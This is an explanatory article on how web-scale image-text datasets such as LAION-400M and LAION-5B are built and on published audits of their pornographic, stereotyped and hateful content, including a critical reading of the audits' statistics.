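# Large image-text datasets such as LAION: audits of content, imbalance and societal harms

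## How image-text datasets are built and audited

An image-text dataset is a collection of pictures, each paired with text that appeared with it on the web. The largest public ones hold from 400 million to 12.8 billion pairs. Developers use them to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which turn a written request into a picture, and vision-language models, which relate pictures to words and can, for example, sort photographs into categories for which they had no labelled examples. Computer vision used to depend on images that people had captioned or labelled by hand, as in MS-COCO, a standard dataset of about 330,000 images. Since 2021 the field has relied on datasets more than a thousand times that size, which software compiles from web pages.

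The best-known public image-text datasets come from LAION, a German non-profit organisation. They are too large for anyone to have looked at most of the pairs before release. Buschek and Thorp calculated in *Models All The Way Down* that looking at each image in LAION-5B for one second, eight hours a day and five days a week, would take 781 years. Most of what anyone knows about the contents therefore comes from audits, which systematically examine the dataset itself rather than a model trained on it.

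### From a web page to a row in a table

LAION builds its datasets from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. By 2022 each snapshot covered around 3 billion pages, according to Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*. When a web page shows an image, its code contains an image tag with the address of the picture file and sometimes an alt-text, a short description meant for the screen readers that blind people use and for images that fail to load. For example, one alt-text in LAION-5B is "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear" ("sunnies" are sunglasses). LAION's program searches Common Crawl's metadata files for image tags that have an alt-text, and keeps the address and alt-text from each. Images without alt-text are excluded at this step, and Buschek and Thorp put the share of web images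 that have one at under 40%.

The program then downloads the picture and applies some crude filters. In *LAION-400M*, which describes the first of LAION's datasets, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) discarded any pair with fewer than five characters of text or an image smaller than 5 kilobytes. They removed duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of the pairs already seen. The filter compared the link and the alt-text but not the pictures, so the same photograph at a second address could stay in.

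Most of the remaining pairs are still junk, and the most important filter uses another AI model, OpenAI's CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. The training procedure takes a batch of N true pairs, compares all N × N combinations of image and text, and adjusts the networks so that the N true pairs get similar vectors and the N² − N false ones get dissimilar vectors. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong texts. Once trained, CLIP can score how well any image and text match.

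The score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line is the product of their lengths. A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. If the image vector is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, a caption with the vector (6, 2, −3), which has length 7, scores (12 + 2 − 6) / (3 × 7) = 8/21, or about 0.38. A second caption, (6, −2, −3), has the same length and scores (12 − 2 − 6) / 21 = 4/21, or about 0.19. LAION-400M kept pairs that scored 0.3 or above, a threshold its builders chose by looking at examples, so it would keep the first pair and drop the second.

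A caption can pass the CLIP filter even if it is inaccurate. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) gave CLIP a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions they had written. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28 and would have failed, while a caption describing Collins as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31 and would have passed. Two hand-written captions cannot show how often this happens on the web, and the auditors call it a corner case, but they emphasize that it was easy to produce.

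LAION-5B's builders lowered the minimum similarity score to 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for all other pairs, which still removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of the pairs in the dataset score within 0.01 of the minimum, so raising the threshold by 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs. Only 22,645 pairs score above 0.5, and the highest-scoring pairs are mostly images containing text that the alt-text repeats. The sunglasses image is in LAION-5B, so its pair must have scored at least 0.26.

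Next, a classifier uses the CLIP vectors to give each image an NSFW ("not safe for work") tag, which estimates how likely it is to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable. It marked under 1% of images in LAION-400M and about 3% in LAION-5B. LAION tried to delete illegal material but deliberately kept pairs that were merely offensive, with their tags, so that users could decide what to filter and researchers could study filtering. LAION then releases the dataset as a table. Each row of LAION-5B holds an identifier, the image's address, the caption, height and width, the similarity score, and scores for NSFW content and watermarks, but not the image itself. To get the images, users run a program that downloads them from the original websites, at about 100 million in 20 hours on one machine. The images they get depend on what those addresses return at the time.

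### Why the captions are poor, and why builders accepted them

People often write alt-text for purposes other than describing the image. Shops on Shopify, which supplied 140 million of LAION-5B's pairs, write it to rank well in search engines. SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, supplied another 72 million and seems to fill in alt-text automatically with text from the slides. Pinterest, which supplied nearly 155 million pairs, or about one in forty, displays alt-text as the visible caption, so its users learned to write one. Buschek and Thorp conclude that the dataset reflects the world as search engines represent it more than as people see it. Much other alt-text is useless as a description. Google researchers had to discard strings such as "1920x1080", "alt_img" and "cristina" from their own collection.

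Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, argued that scale makes up for noise in the data. They trained a CLIP-like model, ALIGN, on 1.8 billion pairs of images and raw alt-text. They removed pornographic images, very small images, and text that was too common, too rare, too short or too long, but skipped the expensive cleaning used for earlier datasets, so the data was nearly free. To test their argument, they trained the same model on Conceptual Captions, a carefully cleaned set of about 3 million pairs, and on random subsets of their own data, then measured how often it ranked a correct caption first for a given image. With the cleaned set, it did so 18.9% of the time. It scored lower with 3 million noisy pairs (8.1%) and 6 million (15.8%), but higher with 12 million (23.8%) and with all 1.8 billion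 (55.4%).

Jia and colleagues' claim that scale can make up for noisy captions has held up for benchmark accuracy, and LAION built on it. Birhane and colleagues object to the word "noise", which suggests that good captions elsewhere in the dataset cancel out bad ones. That works for random errors, such as a stray file name. But if pages keep attaching the same slur or pornographic phrase to pictures of the same group of people, more data adds more examples of that association. Jia and colleagues partly conceded this at the end of their paper, where they warned that harmful alt-text could reinforce harms and that developers might need to rebalance the data to avoid repeating the web's stereotypes.

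### The datasets

The sizes below follow each dataset's own paper or announcement.

| Dataset | Builder | Year | Pairs | Known uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual 12M | Google Research | 2021 | 12,423,374 | Research on captioning and image search |
| LAION-400M | LAION | 2021 | about 413 million | Open copies of CLIP; part of the training data for Google's Imagen |
| LAION-5B | LAION | 2022 | 5.85 billion | Stable Diffusion; Midjourney in part |
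| CommonPool | DataComp project | 2023 | 12.8 billion | Benchmark for filtering methods |
| DataComp-1B | DataComp project | 2023 | 1.4 billion | Training CLIP models |
| Re-LAION-5B | LAION | 2024 | 5,526,641,167 | Research replacement for LAION-5B |
| WebImageText (closed) | OpenAI | 2021 | 400 million | CLIP |
| ALIGN's training set (closed) | Google | 2021 | 1.8 billion | ALIGN |

Conceptual 12M is larger than the hand-made collections but smaller than the giant ones. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual 12M*, loosened the filters used for the original Conceptual Captions and got four times as many pairs. Two raters judged 76.6% of a sample of captions to be a good fit, against 90.3% for the older set. With only 100 examples, the margin of error is about eight points either way, but the drop is larger than that. Unlike LAION's builders, they also replaced people's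 names with a placeholder to protect their privacy, which altered about a quarter of the captions.

LAION-5B has three parts: 2.32 billion pairs in English (LAION-2B-en), 2.26 billion in more than a hundred other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify, often product and place names. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study. Image generators from Stability AI and Midjourney nevertheless reached millions of users. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, to users who state their affiliation and agree to terms. It has about 320 million fewer pairs than the original. The deletions that LAION lists, 65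 million pairs for one edition and 176 million for a stricter one, account for only part of that difference.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, built CommonPool so that research groups could compete to find the best filter. They therefore applied no CLIP threshold, unlike LAION, and comparisons between the datasets go wrong when people forget this. They extracted about 88 billion links with alt-text from Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion and got 16.8 billion. They then deleted material that text and image classifiers flagged as unsafe, whereas LAION had tagged such material. This removed about 19% and left 13.6 billion. Removing near-copies of test images left 13.1 billion, from which they randomly sampled the final 12.8 billion. The download program also blurs detected faces unless the user turns this off. DataComp-1B is the best subset that the builders obtained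 with their own filters. A CLIP model trained on it reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, against 75.5% for OpenAI's original CLIP model with the same amount of training compute.

Little is known about how companies use CommonPool. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, including subsets. They also note that the licence permits commercial use, although the builders intended the data for research.

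To build WebImageText, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms. They took at most 20,000 pairs per term, which keeps common subjects from swamping rare ones. OpenAI released CLIP, the model trained on this data, but *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the dataset is still unreleased and that most attempts to reproduce CLIP use LAION's datasets instead. Nearly all audit findings concern open datasets because auditors can access them. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the closed datasets are cleaner.

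### How an audit works

An audit of a dataset this large usually follows the same steps. The auditors draw a random sample and run a detector on it. The detector may be a neural network that scores images for nudity or a simple search for words in captions. The auditors choose a score above which an item counts as a hit, look at the hits to remove mistakes, and scale the result up to the full dataset.

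A detector's precision is the share of its hits that are correct, and its recall is the share of true cases that it finds. Hong and colleagues report that in the builders' own comparison, SCRFD, the face detector behind CommonPool's blurring, had a precision of 75.87% and a recall of 90.53%, while Amazon's commercial Rekognition had 86.09% and 93.75%. At those rates, if SCRFD marks 1,000 faces, about 759 are real. These are 90.53% of all the faces present, so the true total is 759 / 0.9053, or roughly 838, and the detector has missed about 79. In general, the true number is the number of hits times precision, divided by recall. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

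Even a good detector can have low precision when the content it looks for is rare. If one in 100,000 pairs contains such content, a sample of 12.8 million pairs has 128 cases. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless images would return 127 correct hits and about 12,800 false ones, a precision of about 1%. Auditors therefore check hits by hand. Hong and colleagues found that a tool for detecting personal data flagged random strings of digits as bank account numbers, so they treated its output as a list of candidates and counted only those they had confirmed.

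Recall is harder to measure because it requires searching the items that the detector did not flag. If one pair in 100,000 contains the content, a person would have to view about ten million random pairs to find a hundred examples. Audits of rare material therefore tend to report the number of confirmed cases, which is a minimum because an unknown number are missed.

Estimating a total from a sample introduces chance error, which a confidence interval expresses. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true figure in 95% of repeated samples. Hong and colleagues examined a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, 0.1% of CommonPool. They counted 315 pairs from websites in a US certification scheme for children's privacy, which gives an estimate of 315,000 for the whole pool. Chance variation in a count of rare items is about the square root of the count,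 here 18. Allowing twice that in either direction gives a range of 279,000 to 351,000 for the pool. Their published interval, 272,000 to 358,000, is slightly wider because they corrected for making several estimates at once. These intervals don't account for a detector's mistakes, which can make the estimate wrong even when the interval is narrow.

Dead links also introduce error into audits. Every image in CommonPool was downloadable in early 2023, but when Hong and colleagues fetched their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, 2.7 million in all. Just over a third of the failures were broken addresses, and in another 19% the website refused access. Missing images were on average larger, contained more detected faces and matched their captions better, though the differences were slight. Links failed more often than average when captions mentioned invoices or credit cards, and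 much less often when they mentioned résumés. An audit of images therefore undercounts what the first users downloaded, and two audits of the same dataset a couple of years apart cover somewhat different images.

A text search avoids this problem because captions and addresses stay in the table after the image has gone. It can also cover every row and needs no extrapolation. A third method is to type words into a search tool that returns the images whose CLIP vectors lie closest. This shows that something is present but not how common it is. Birhane and colleagues used such a tool on LAION-400M and acknowledged that the results might partly reflect CLIP's own associations, so they also counted words in the table.

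### The precedents: ImageNet and Tiny Images

Auditors had already forced changes to two older datasets. ImageNet, released in 2009, has over 14 million images in 21,841 categories taken from WordNet, a database of English words. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) describes a public project that let people upload photographs of themselves and get back ImageNet's labels, including "rape suspect" and "alcoholic". ImageNet's own team judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people to be potentially offensive, and concluded in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) that at most 158 should stay. This did not affect the 1,000-category subset that most researchers use, because its only categories for people are bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver. But Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, examined that subset and found voyeuristic beach photographs under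 harmless labels such as "bikini". They could identify some of the women by name using commercial reverse image search.

They also looked at 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from MIT and New York University that used the same vocabulary, and found racial slurs used as category names. Nearly 2,000 images were labelled with one of the worst slurs, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. The dataset's owners took it offline in 2020, apologised and asked others to delete their copies. According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), they said they did not try to repair it because there were too many images and, at 32 by 32 pixels, these were too small for people to recognise reliably. ImageNet's team had chosen to repair its dataset, with limited effect. In 2021 Birhane and colleagues found that developers, including Google's, were still training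 on the unfiltered version of ImageNet. Both datasets had a fixed list of labels that a person could read in full, whereas LAION-400M, released in 2021, had 413 million free-text captions.

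## Sexual content and stereotypes in LAION-400M

LAION released LAION-400M in August 2021 with a public search portal for finding images in the dataset by text. Users soon complained that harmless searches returned pornography. In the first audit of the dataset, published that October, Birhane and colleagues ran their own searches, then counted words in the dataset's table to find out whether the search engine was to blame. In the dataset's announcement, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, Schuhmann (2021) had already put sexual and similar content at less than 1% and concluded that this was "not an issue".

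### Searches in the portal

The auditors used the portal as it stood on 12 September 2021, and the search terms they report were not sexual. Many named an ethnic group or nationality, such as "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "Black woman". Others were words for female relatives, including "Aunty", "Mummy" and "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother). The terms also included "big" and "small". All of these returned images that plainly came from pornographic websites. Some of the images showed sexual violence, and some were doctored pictures of famous women.

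The auditors also tried words that might bring out other stereotypes: "CEO", "beautiful", "handsome", "African", "European", "terrorist", "best president" and "worst president". They interpreted the results as reflecting an Anglo-centric, Eurocentric and potentially white-supremacist outlook. They support this with blurred screenshots but do not count how many results fit a given stereotype.

The portal results prove that LAION-400M contained links to pornography, some of it violent, but they don't show how much. For example, if tens of thousands of images in the dataset match "Latina" and a tenth of them are pornographic, the first screen can still be all pornography because CLIP ranks the images.

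CLIP itself may well have associated such words with pornography. Birhane and colleagues point to a unit inside one version of CLIP that responds most strongly to sexual images and phrases, which suggests that OpenAI's unreleased training data contained pornography too. Such an association would push pornographic images up the portal's rankings. It would also have made them more likely to enter the dataset, since LAION kept the pairs that CLIP scored as similar.

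### Counting words in the table

To avoid relying on the search engine, the auditors downloaded all 413,871,335 rows of the table. They selected the captions containing "Desi" (a word for people and things from the Indian subcontinent), "Nun" or "Latina", three search terms that had repeatedly brought up pornography. Then they checked whether the caption or the image's address contained any of seven strings: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a swear word. The last three columns show how LAION's own NSFW tag had labelled the images in rows with at least one of these strings.

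| Word in caption | Captions | With a listed string | Share | Tagged "NSFW" | Tagged "UNSURE" | Tagged "UNLIKELY" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 34.1% | 164 | 2,291 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 16.4% | 273 | 863 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 28.2% | 918 | 5,724 | 4,013 |

These percentages are less trustworthy if the program counted search terms that appeared inside longer words. "Hot" is part of "photo", "shot" and "hotel"; "sex" is part of "Essex" and "unisex"; and "rape" is part of "grape". The program would then have counted every picture stored in a folder called "photos" as a match for "hot".

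The paper does not say whether its searches matched only whole words or also fragments of longer ones. It describes the selection of captions as a simple string match, and for the seven strings it says only that the program checked whether they "existed" in either field. The auditors shared a notebook for their CLIP experiments, but the paper links to no code for the count. A fragment search for "Desi" would also have found "design", "designer" and "desire". The audit found 34,516 captions, or one in 12,000, which is far too few for such a search in a dataset full of shop listings. The program must therefore have matched "Desi" as a separate word, or something close to it. It may have treated the seven strings in the same way, but web addresses run words together, so a whole-word search would miss the names of many pornographic sites, which is a reason to suspect that the auditors accepted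 fragments, at least in addresses.

Even in the worst case, some of the effect survives. Suppose that a share *b* of captions are accidental hits, and that this share is the same for all three words. All the hits for "Nun", real and accidental, come to 16.4%, so *b* cannot be higher than that. If *t* is the share of captions with a real hit, the observed share is

observed = t + (1 − t) × b, so t = (observed − b) / (1 − b)

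With *b* at its maximum of 0.164, *t* is 0.177 / 0.836, or about 21%, for "Desi" and 0.118 / 0.836, or about 14%, for "Latina". The true shares would then lie between 21% and 34% for "Desi" and between 14% and 28% for "Latina". The same reasoning gives no lower limit for "Nun". These limits depend on the assumption that accidents are equally common for each word, which nobody has checked.

Whole-word matching would not remove every mistake either. It would still count a shop's captions for an adult-size nun costume or hot Desi snacks as hits. The auditors call for much more sophisticated methods than string matching. The audit would also have been much more informative with a comparison word, such as "Swedish" or "doctor", to show how often the seven strings appear in captions with no particular link to pornography. The auditors chose the three words because the portal had already returned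 pornography for them, so the percentages do not generalize to other words for women or ethnic groups.

Still, the count directly measures text that people or their software put on web pages, whereas the portal's results depend on CLIP's ranking. Sexual vocabulary often appears alongside "Desi" and "Latina" in that text, and a model trained on the dataset learns from those captions.

### The NSFW tag

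LAION's proposed remedy was for users to filter out whatever its tag marked. Of the 11,782 hits in the "Desi" row, the tag marked 164 (1.4%) as "NSFW" and 79% as "UNLIKELY". Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the tag was unreliable.

Schuhmann explains that LAION's program assigned the tag by comparing each image's CLIP vector with the vectors for a list of category words, some harmless ("selfie", "illustration", "landscape") and some sexual. If the two closest categories were both sexual, the image was tagged "NSFW". If only one was, it was tagged "UNSURE", and if neither was, "UNLIKELY". This rule is crude because a nude selfie lies close to "selfie" and could easily end up as "UNSURE". Users who deleted only the rows marked "NSFW" would then have kept it.

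The "Desi" row alone cannot show that the tag was unreliable, however, because it compares one unchecked detector with another. The tag presumably missed some pornographic images among the 9,327 marked "UNLIKELY". Others may have been accidental string matches, in which case the tag was right. Still others may have been harmless photographs with pornographic captions, a pairing the auditors found repeatedly. The tag was right about those images too, but it could not flag the captions because it never used the text. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a follow-up audit, makes the same point about LAION's later detector and recommends filtering text and images together.

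The tag marked 62% of the "Latina" hits and 41% of the "Nun" hits as either "NSFW" or "UNSURE", compared with 21% of the "Desi" hits. Either the tag worked worse on images with "Desi" captions, or fewer of those hits were sexual images. The table understates what the tag originally caught because, before release, LAION deleted pairs that had either tag and captions with words about children or teenagers, as a precaution against illegal material.

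Looking at a few hundred of the hits would have settled most of this. Most of the images were available. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a copy from September 2022 that contained 90.7% of the pairs. But such checks are hard on the people who do them. Birhane and colleagues describe nausea and headaches from the viewing they did, and they worked away from their offices to avoid exposing colleagues to the images.

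The best evidence against the tag comes from LAION itself. Schuhmann reports that LAION's team labelled 3,456 samples by hand and compared the labels with the tag:

| | Tag positive | Tag negative |
|---|---|---|
| Actually NSFW | 4 | 8 |
| Not NSFW | 73 | 3,371 |

The tag flagged 77 images, of which 4 were unsafe, a precision of 5%. It found 4 of the 12 unsafe images in the sample, a recall of 33%, though with so few unsafe images anything from about 10% to 65% is plausible. The announcement describes the tag as cautious, accepting false alarms in order to miss little, but in this sample it raised many false alarms and still missed most of the unsafe images. Anyone who trained a model on the "safe" part of LAION-400M probably trained it on a good deal of pornography.

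### How much sexual content there is

Twelve unsafe images in 3,456 is 0.35%, which is consistent with Schuhmann's "less than 1%". At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 1.4 million unsafe images, though chance variation alone could put the number between roughly 600,000 and 2.3 million. The LAION-400M paper gives the same "less than 1%" as the share of images that the tag detected, which is hard to reconcile with the 77 hits in the sample, or 2.2%. This may be because "UNSURE" was counted as positive in the hand check but not in the paper.

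LAION's low figure and the audit's high ones are compatible, because pornography can be rare overall and still make up a large part of what the dataset holds for a particular word. All the hits for "Desi", "Nun" and "Latina" together come to 25,201 rows, or 0.006% of the dataset. At least 918 of the 37,769 "Latina" captions, or 2.4%, belong to images that LAION itself tagged "NSFW", compared with under 1% in the dataset as a whole. The 918 is a minimum because the audit gives tags only for rows that also had one of the seven strings. The low overall percentage is therefore not reassuring, since what a model learns about Latina women depends on the images that come with that word, however many unrelated images the dataset contains.

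For LAION-5B, LAION replaced the tag with a trained detector, and Schuhmann and colleagues cite the 2021 audit as one reason. They collected about 682,000 training images in five classes: neutral pictures, drawings, pornography, pornographic cartoons, and "sexy" images. The detector gives each image a score between 0 and 1, so users can set their own threshold. Beaumont (2022) reported in LAION's announcement of the dataset that, at a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 2.9% of the English images, 3.3% of those captioned in other languages, and 3% of the rest. That comes to about 180 million images.

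The shares of sexual content reported for LAION-400M (0.35%) and LAION-5B (3%) were measured differently, so we cannot conclude that the share in LAION-5B is several times as high. The 0.35% comes from people looking at images, while the 3% is what a detector flagged, with a class for merely suggestive pictures. LAION reports that the detector was right on 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled test images, but half of those were unsafe, whereas nearly all images in the dataset are harmless. If the detector wrongly flagged 4% of harmless images, it would flag more than the 2.9% it flagged in the English part even if that part had no sexual content, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary web images must be lower. The estimate of the true share depends heavily on that rate. If the detector catches 96% of sexual images, a false-alarm rate of 1% implies a true share of 2.0% in the English part, while a rate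 of 2.5% implies 0.4%, close to the hand count for LAION-400M.

More recent detectors give a figure in between. *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, started from a pool of about 121 million images, partly from LAION-2B-en. The first filter removed 1.29 million LAION images that were missing from the "safe" edition of Re-LAION. The second removed every image flagged by any one of three detectors, which was another 1.19 million, or 1% of what was left. The single-flag rule was meant to miss fewer unsafe images, although it also removed some harmless ones.

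### Words for sexual orientation and gender identity

Pornography appears alongside queer identity terms in LAION-400M, as well as terms for women and ethnic groups. In *SoUnD Framework*, Google researchers Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) propose a general method for analysing how a dataset represents people and test it on these queer identity terms. They used one classifier to assign topics to captions and another to detect sexual content in images, then looked at which topics were most strongly associated with each term.

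The single words most associated with a queer identity term were mostly other queer identity terms, as expected, but its most prominent topics included sexual ones. Sexual topics were also prominent for "heterosexuality", whose most frequent topic was a category of gay pornography. Presumably few ordinary captions mention that someone is heterosexual, so those that do use the word come largely from pornographic sites. "Transsexual", which the researchers describe as generally derogatory, was also strongly linked to sexual topics.

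Díaz and colleagues call this a toy example. They report which topics rank highest but not how accurate the classifiers are, so their results are better evidence for the direction of the association than for its size. They estimate that filtering out sexual content could remove nearly half of all instances of some identity terms. A developer who filters the data to stop an image generator from producing pornography would then train it on far fewer examples of the people those terms describe.

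The researchers suggest two ways around this. Developers could filter the data and then rebalance it, for example by adding non-sexual images of the same groups. Or they could keep the sexual captions and label them as sexual, so that a model learns to recognise sexual content without readily producing it. The second option leaves pornography in the training data, and the researchers note that much of it became public without the consent of the sex workers in it.

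## Hateful captions and the effect of scale

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examines what share of captions attack people for their race, sex, religion or origin, and whether that share changes as a dataset grows. It compares the captions of LAION-400M with those of the 5.6 times larger LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The 2021 audit of LAION-400M had counted sexual words beside a few search terms but answered neither question. The effect of dataset size is relevant to Jia and colleagues' argument that more data makes up for bad captions.

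### The Hate Content Rate

LAION distributes LAION-400M as 32 files and LAION-2B-en as 128. The auditors randomly sampled 100,000 rows from each file, for a total of 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger, under 1% of each. They ran the captions through *pysentimiento*, a free toolkit for extracting opinions from social media posts (Pérez, Giudici and Luque, 2021). Its hate-speech model gives each text three scores between 0 and 1. The "hateful" score estimates whether the text is hate speech, the "targeted" score whether it is aimed at someone in particular, and the "aggressive" score whether it is violent or openly hostile. As Girrbach and colleagues explain, the model was trained on a 2019 collection of examples about women and immigrants, so it may do worse on hatred of other groups.

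Birhane and colleagues define the Hate Content Rate (HCR) for each type of score and each threshold τ:

HCR(τ) = 100 × (sampled captions that score above τ) / (all sampled captions)

A combined measure, "any of the three", counts a caption if its highest score is above the threshold τ. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the paper, lists the scores of some captions. One caption, for a T-shirt with the slogan "shut up and be a don like nancy", scored 0.395 for hateful, 0.559 for targeted and 0.128 for aggressive. At a threshold of 0.5, it counts under "any of the three" but not as hateful.

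### The two rates

At that threshold, the combined rate was higher in the larger dataset. The last two rows of the table show the rates multiplied by the size of the sample and by the size of the full dataset.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Hate Content Rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |
| Flagged captions in the sample | about 9,500 | about 44,000 |
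| Flagged captions in the full dataset | 1.21 to 1.26 million | 7.9 to 8.05 million |

The paper's main figure is a rise of about 12%. The auditors compared the top of the lower interval with the bottom of the higher one, which gives (0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304, or 12.2% (12.26% in their own calculation). This choice is cautious. The central estimates, 0.298% and 0.344%, differ by 15%, and a 95% interval for the rise runs from about 13% to 18%, so chance in the sampling cannot explain the difference.

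Two of the published numbers do not fit the rest. Birhane and colleagues put the flagged captions in LAION-2B-en at 7.9 to 8.6 million, but 8.6 million would be 0.371% of 2.32 billion, well above the top of their interval. The correct upper end is about 8.05 million, so 8.6 may be a misprint for 8.06. They also give the same rates, 0.298% and 0.344%, for both "any of the three" and "hateful" alone. Both can be true only if almost every caption flagged as targeted or aggressive was also flagged as hateful, with fewer than about 32 exceptions among the 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M. Yet two of the five captions printed in the first version, the T-shirt and a plea to tell a man to burn his trousers, are exceptions, so one of the two labels is probably wrong. The comparison between the datasets still holds if the same label is wrong for both.

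The auditors also calculated a rate for each file and compared the 32 rates with the 128 in a t-test, which sets the difference between two averages against the spread around them. For hateful captions they report an effect size of 2.64, meaning that the averages lie 2.64 times the typical spread apart. That is very large by the usual conventions, but it is a poor measure of hate. A file's sample contains about 300 flagged captions, so chance alone should spread the files' rates by about 0.017 percentage points, and 32 files should then range from about 0.26% to 0.33%, as they did. The files differ only because of random sampling, so the effect size depends on how many captions the auditors took from each. With 10,000 captions per file instead of 100,000, it would have been about 0.8.

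### Whether scale is the cause

The first version's title includes the phrase "hate scaling laws". The later version dropped the phrase but still concludes that "scale exacerbates hateful content". A scaling law describes how a quantity changes over a range of sizes, but two datasets supply only two points, which curves of almost any shape could fit. Size alone also cannot raise a percentage, since a random tenth of LAION-2B-en would have about the same Hate Content Rate as the whole. If the rate rose, it was because LAION collected or filtered the additional pairs differently.

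One known difference is the lower CLIP threshold, 0.28 instead of 0.3. When LAION released LAION-400M, its team wrote that 0.28 or 0.29 "also seemed okay in many cases" but that they chose 0.3 to be conservative. Birhane and colleagues suspect that LAION later lowered the threshold to get the dataset past 5 billion pairs, though they have no documentary evidence of this. They name the change as a possible explanation for the higher rate. This could be tested by recalculating the rate for LAION-2B-en using only the pairs that score 0.3 or above. The threshold would explain the increase if the rate fell back to 0.298%, but not if it stayed at 0.344%.

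The auditors also hypothesize that LAION's program reached worse parts of Common Crawl as it collected more. Repetition is another possible explanation. The auditors cite an estimate that nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en, about 700 million, are duplicates. The Hate Content Rate counts rows, so a shop's offensive T-shirt slogan that appears on thousands of pages is counted thousands of times. A few such captions could change a rate this low without any change in how much hateful text people write.

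Birhane and colleagues also warn against extrapolating from one dataset to a larger one. Applying the top of the LAION-400M interval to LAION-2B-en would have predicted 7.1 million flagged captions, over 800,000 fewer than the lowest estimate from LAION-2B-en itself. They attribute the gap to links between web pages, which make the captions non-independent. But a random sample of rows gives a sound estimate for the table it came from, however the pages are linked. The prediction would have failed because LAION-2B-en is a different collection rather than an extension of LAION-400M. They are still right that an audit of one dataset does not establish the rate in its successor.

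Even at a constant rate of 0.298%, the larger dataset would have contained 5.6 times as many flagged captions, so the idea that good captions drown out bad ones still fails. To get a bigger dataset from the same web, builders must also search more of it or accept worse matches, so growth may well raise the rate in practice, as it did in this one comparison.

### False alarms

All of this assumes that the flagged captions are hateful, but with content this rare most of them could be false alarms. Let π be the true share of hateful captions, *s* the classifier's recall, and *f* the share of harmless captions that it wrongly flags. Then

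measured rate = π × s + (1 − π) × f

Suppose that 0.15% of captions are hateful, and that the classifier flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless ones (*f*). These figures are invented, and generous for a hate-speech classifier. In a million captions, 1,500 are hateful, and the classifier flags 1,200 of them. It also flags 1,997 of the 998,500 harmless captions. The measured rate is 3,197 in a million, or 0.32%, which is between the two published rates but more than twice the true rate. Of the flagged captions, 62% are harmless.

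The audit does not include a manual count of correct hits. The five captions in the first version all pass the threshold on at least one score. Two are violent or degrading pornography. One is a headline claiming that Biden's spending will go to illegal immigrants, which scored 0.902 for hateful and which some readers would call hostile politics rather than hate speech. The other two are the jokes about clothes. Five captions are too few to establish the classifier's precision, but they show what sort of text it flags. Some hits are clearly correct. Birhane and colleagues also reproduce images captioned with the word "gorilla" that the classifier had flagged as hateful, as examples of how the datasets dehumanise Black people.

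Errors of this kind may affect some groups more than others. The auditors cite research by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who found that classifiers trained on hate-speech datasets flag tweets in African-American English as abusive much more often than other tweets. A filter based on such a classifier would remove some speech by the people it is meant to protect.

The absolute rate is therefore weak evidence. The true share of hateful captions could be well below 0.3%, or above it if the classifier misses more than it wrongly flags. The comparison between datasets is more reliable, because constant errors partly cancel. If *s* and *f* are the same for both datasets, a higher measured rate requires a higher true share, and false alarms make the relative rise look smaller than it is. With the error rates of the example, the published figures imply true shares of 0.12% and 0.18%, a rise of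 nearly half. But the errors may differ between datasets. If *f* rose from 0.2% in LAION-400M to 0.25% in LAION-2B-en, perhaps because the newer dataset had more headlines and joke T-shirts, the measured rate would rise just as much even if the true share stayed the same.

Reading 400 randomly chosen hits from each dataset would largely settle this, because it would give the precision to within about five percentage points. Birhane and colleagues published their scores for all 16 million captions, so anyone could do this check.

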